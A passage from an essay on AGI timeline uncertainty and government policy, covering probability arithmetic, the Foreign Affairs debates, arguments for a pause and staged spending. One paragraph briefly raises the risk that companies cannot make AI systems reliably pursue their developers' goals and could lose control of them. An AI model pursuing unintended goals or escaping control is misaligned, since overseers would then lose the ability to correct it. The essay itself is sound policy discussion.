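These yearly rates do not distinguish delay from failure. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance of an obstacle that blocks AGI until after 2040, and otherwise a 20% chance of success every year from 2027. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2040 is almost the same as before:

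0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8^14 ≈ 0.33

In the second calculation, though, each year without AGI raises the probability that the obstacle exists, from 30% at the start to 51% after four years and 91% after fourteen. A country that had waited until 2040 would almost certainly have to find a new method, whereas in the first calculation it could still expect a 4% chance of AGI each year. So two people who agree on the chance of having no AGI by 2040 can still disagree about whether it would then make sense to keep going.

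### What governments can do without knowing the answer

Governments have to choose budgets and laws before anyone can settle these numbers. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman suggest planning for eight possible futures. These combine two answers to each of three questions, which are whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. A policy can be sensible in some futures and wasteful in others. If AI levels off and rivals can copy it cheaply, for example, a country gains little by paying to be first.

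According to AllMind's summary, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in another *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), that the limits of current AI make superintelligence unlikely soon, and that the United States should instead put existing AI to work across government and industry, much as China does. The 2026 results have weakened their premise, since AI has passed several of its limits faster than almost anyone expected. Their advice holds up better, because trained staff, good data and reformed procedures are useful whether AGI arrives in 2028 or not at all. Schmidt, who was right about mathematics, and Selina Xu also argued in a *New York Times* article that the country should stop obsessing over AGI, as Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* reports. So one can expect very fast progress and still oppose a strategy built around AGI.

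Those who consider AGI urgent reply that a policy of adoption does not address the most dangerous futures. If AI can replace human researchers in 2027, Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause, or at least slow substantially, and governments to negotiate an international agreement. They do not think companies are on track to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. They also warn that China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. If they are right, a government that waited for proof that AGI was possible would have no time to prepare.

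The more a precaution costs, the more likely AGI must be to justify it. Suppose AGI would cause $1 trillion in damage to an unprepared country, and a precaution would prevent all of it. If the precaution costs $10 billion, it is worth buying when the chance of AGI is above 1%, and even the cautious panel's answers imply a higher chance than that for the next decade. If it costs $500 billion, as a long pause might, the chance has to be above 50%. Lifland and colleagues would object that losing control of AI could cost far more than $1 trillion, in which case a pause would be justified at a much lower probability. Much of the dispute about a pause is therefore about how bad the outcome could be, which a better forecast of AGI's arrival date would not resolve.

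Modest precautions are easier to agree on. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) found that participants in its discussions broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could threaten national security and global stability, despite uncertainty about the date of AGI. Much of that danger, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, does not require AGI. Governments can protect laboratories against theft, test new models and require companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research. Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence, so even a confidential report to a government would be an improvement.

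Governments can also spend in stages. Power lines and general-purpose data centres keep much of their value if AI progress levels off, but a huge training run does not. A small part of the budget could go to methods that differ from the leading one, which would help most if the main effort fails. A government could also write down which results would justify each new stage, such as better scores on open-ended research or on paid work that models were not trained on. It should do this before seeing the results, so that it cannot redefine success later.
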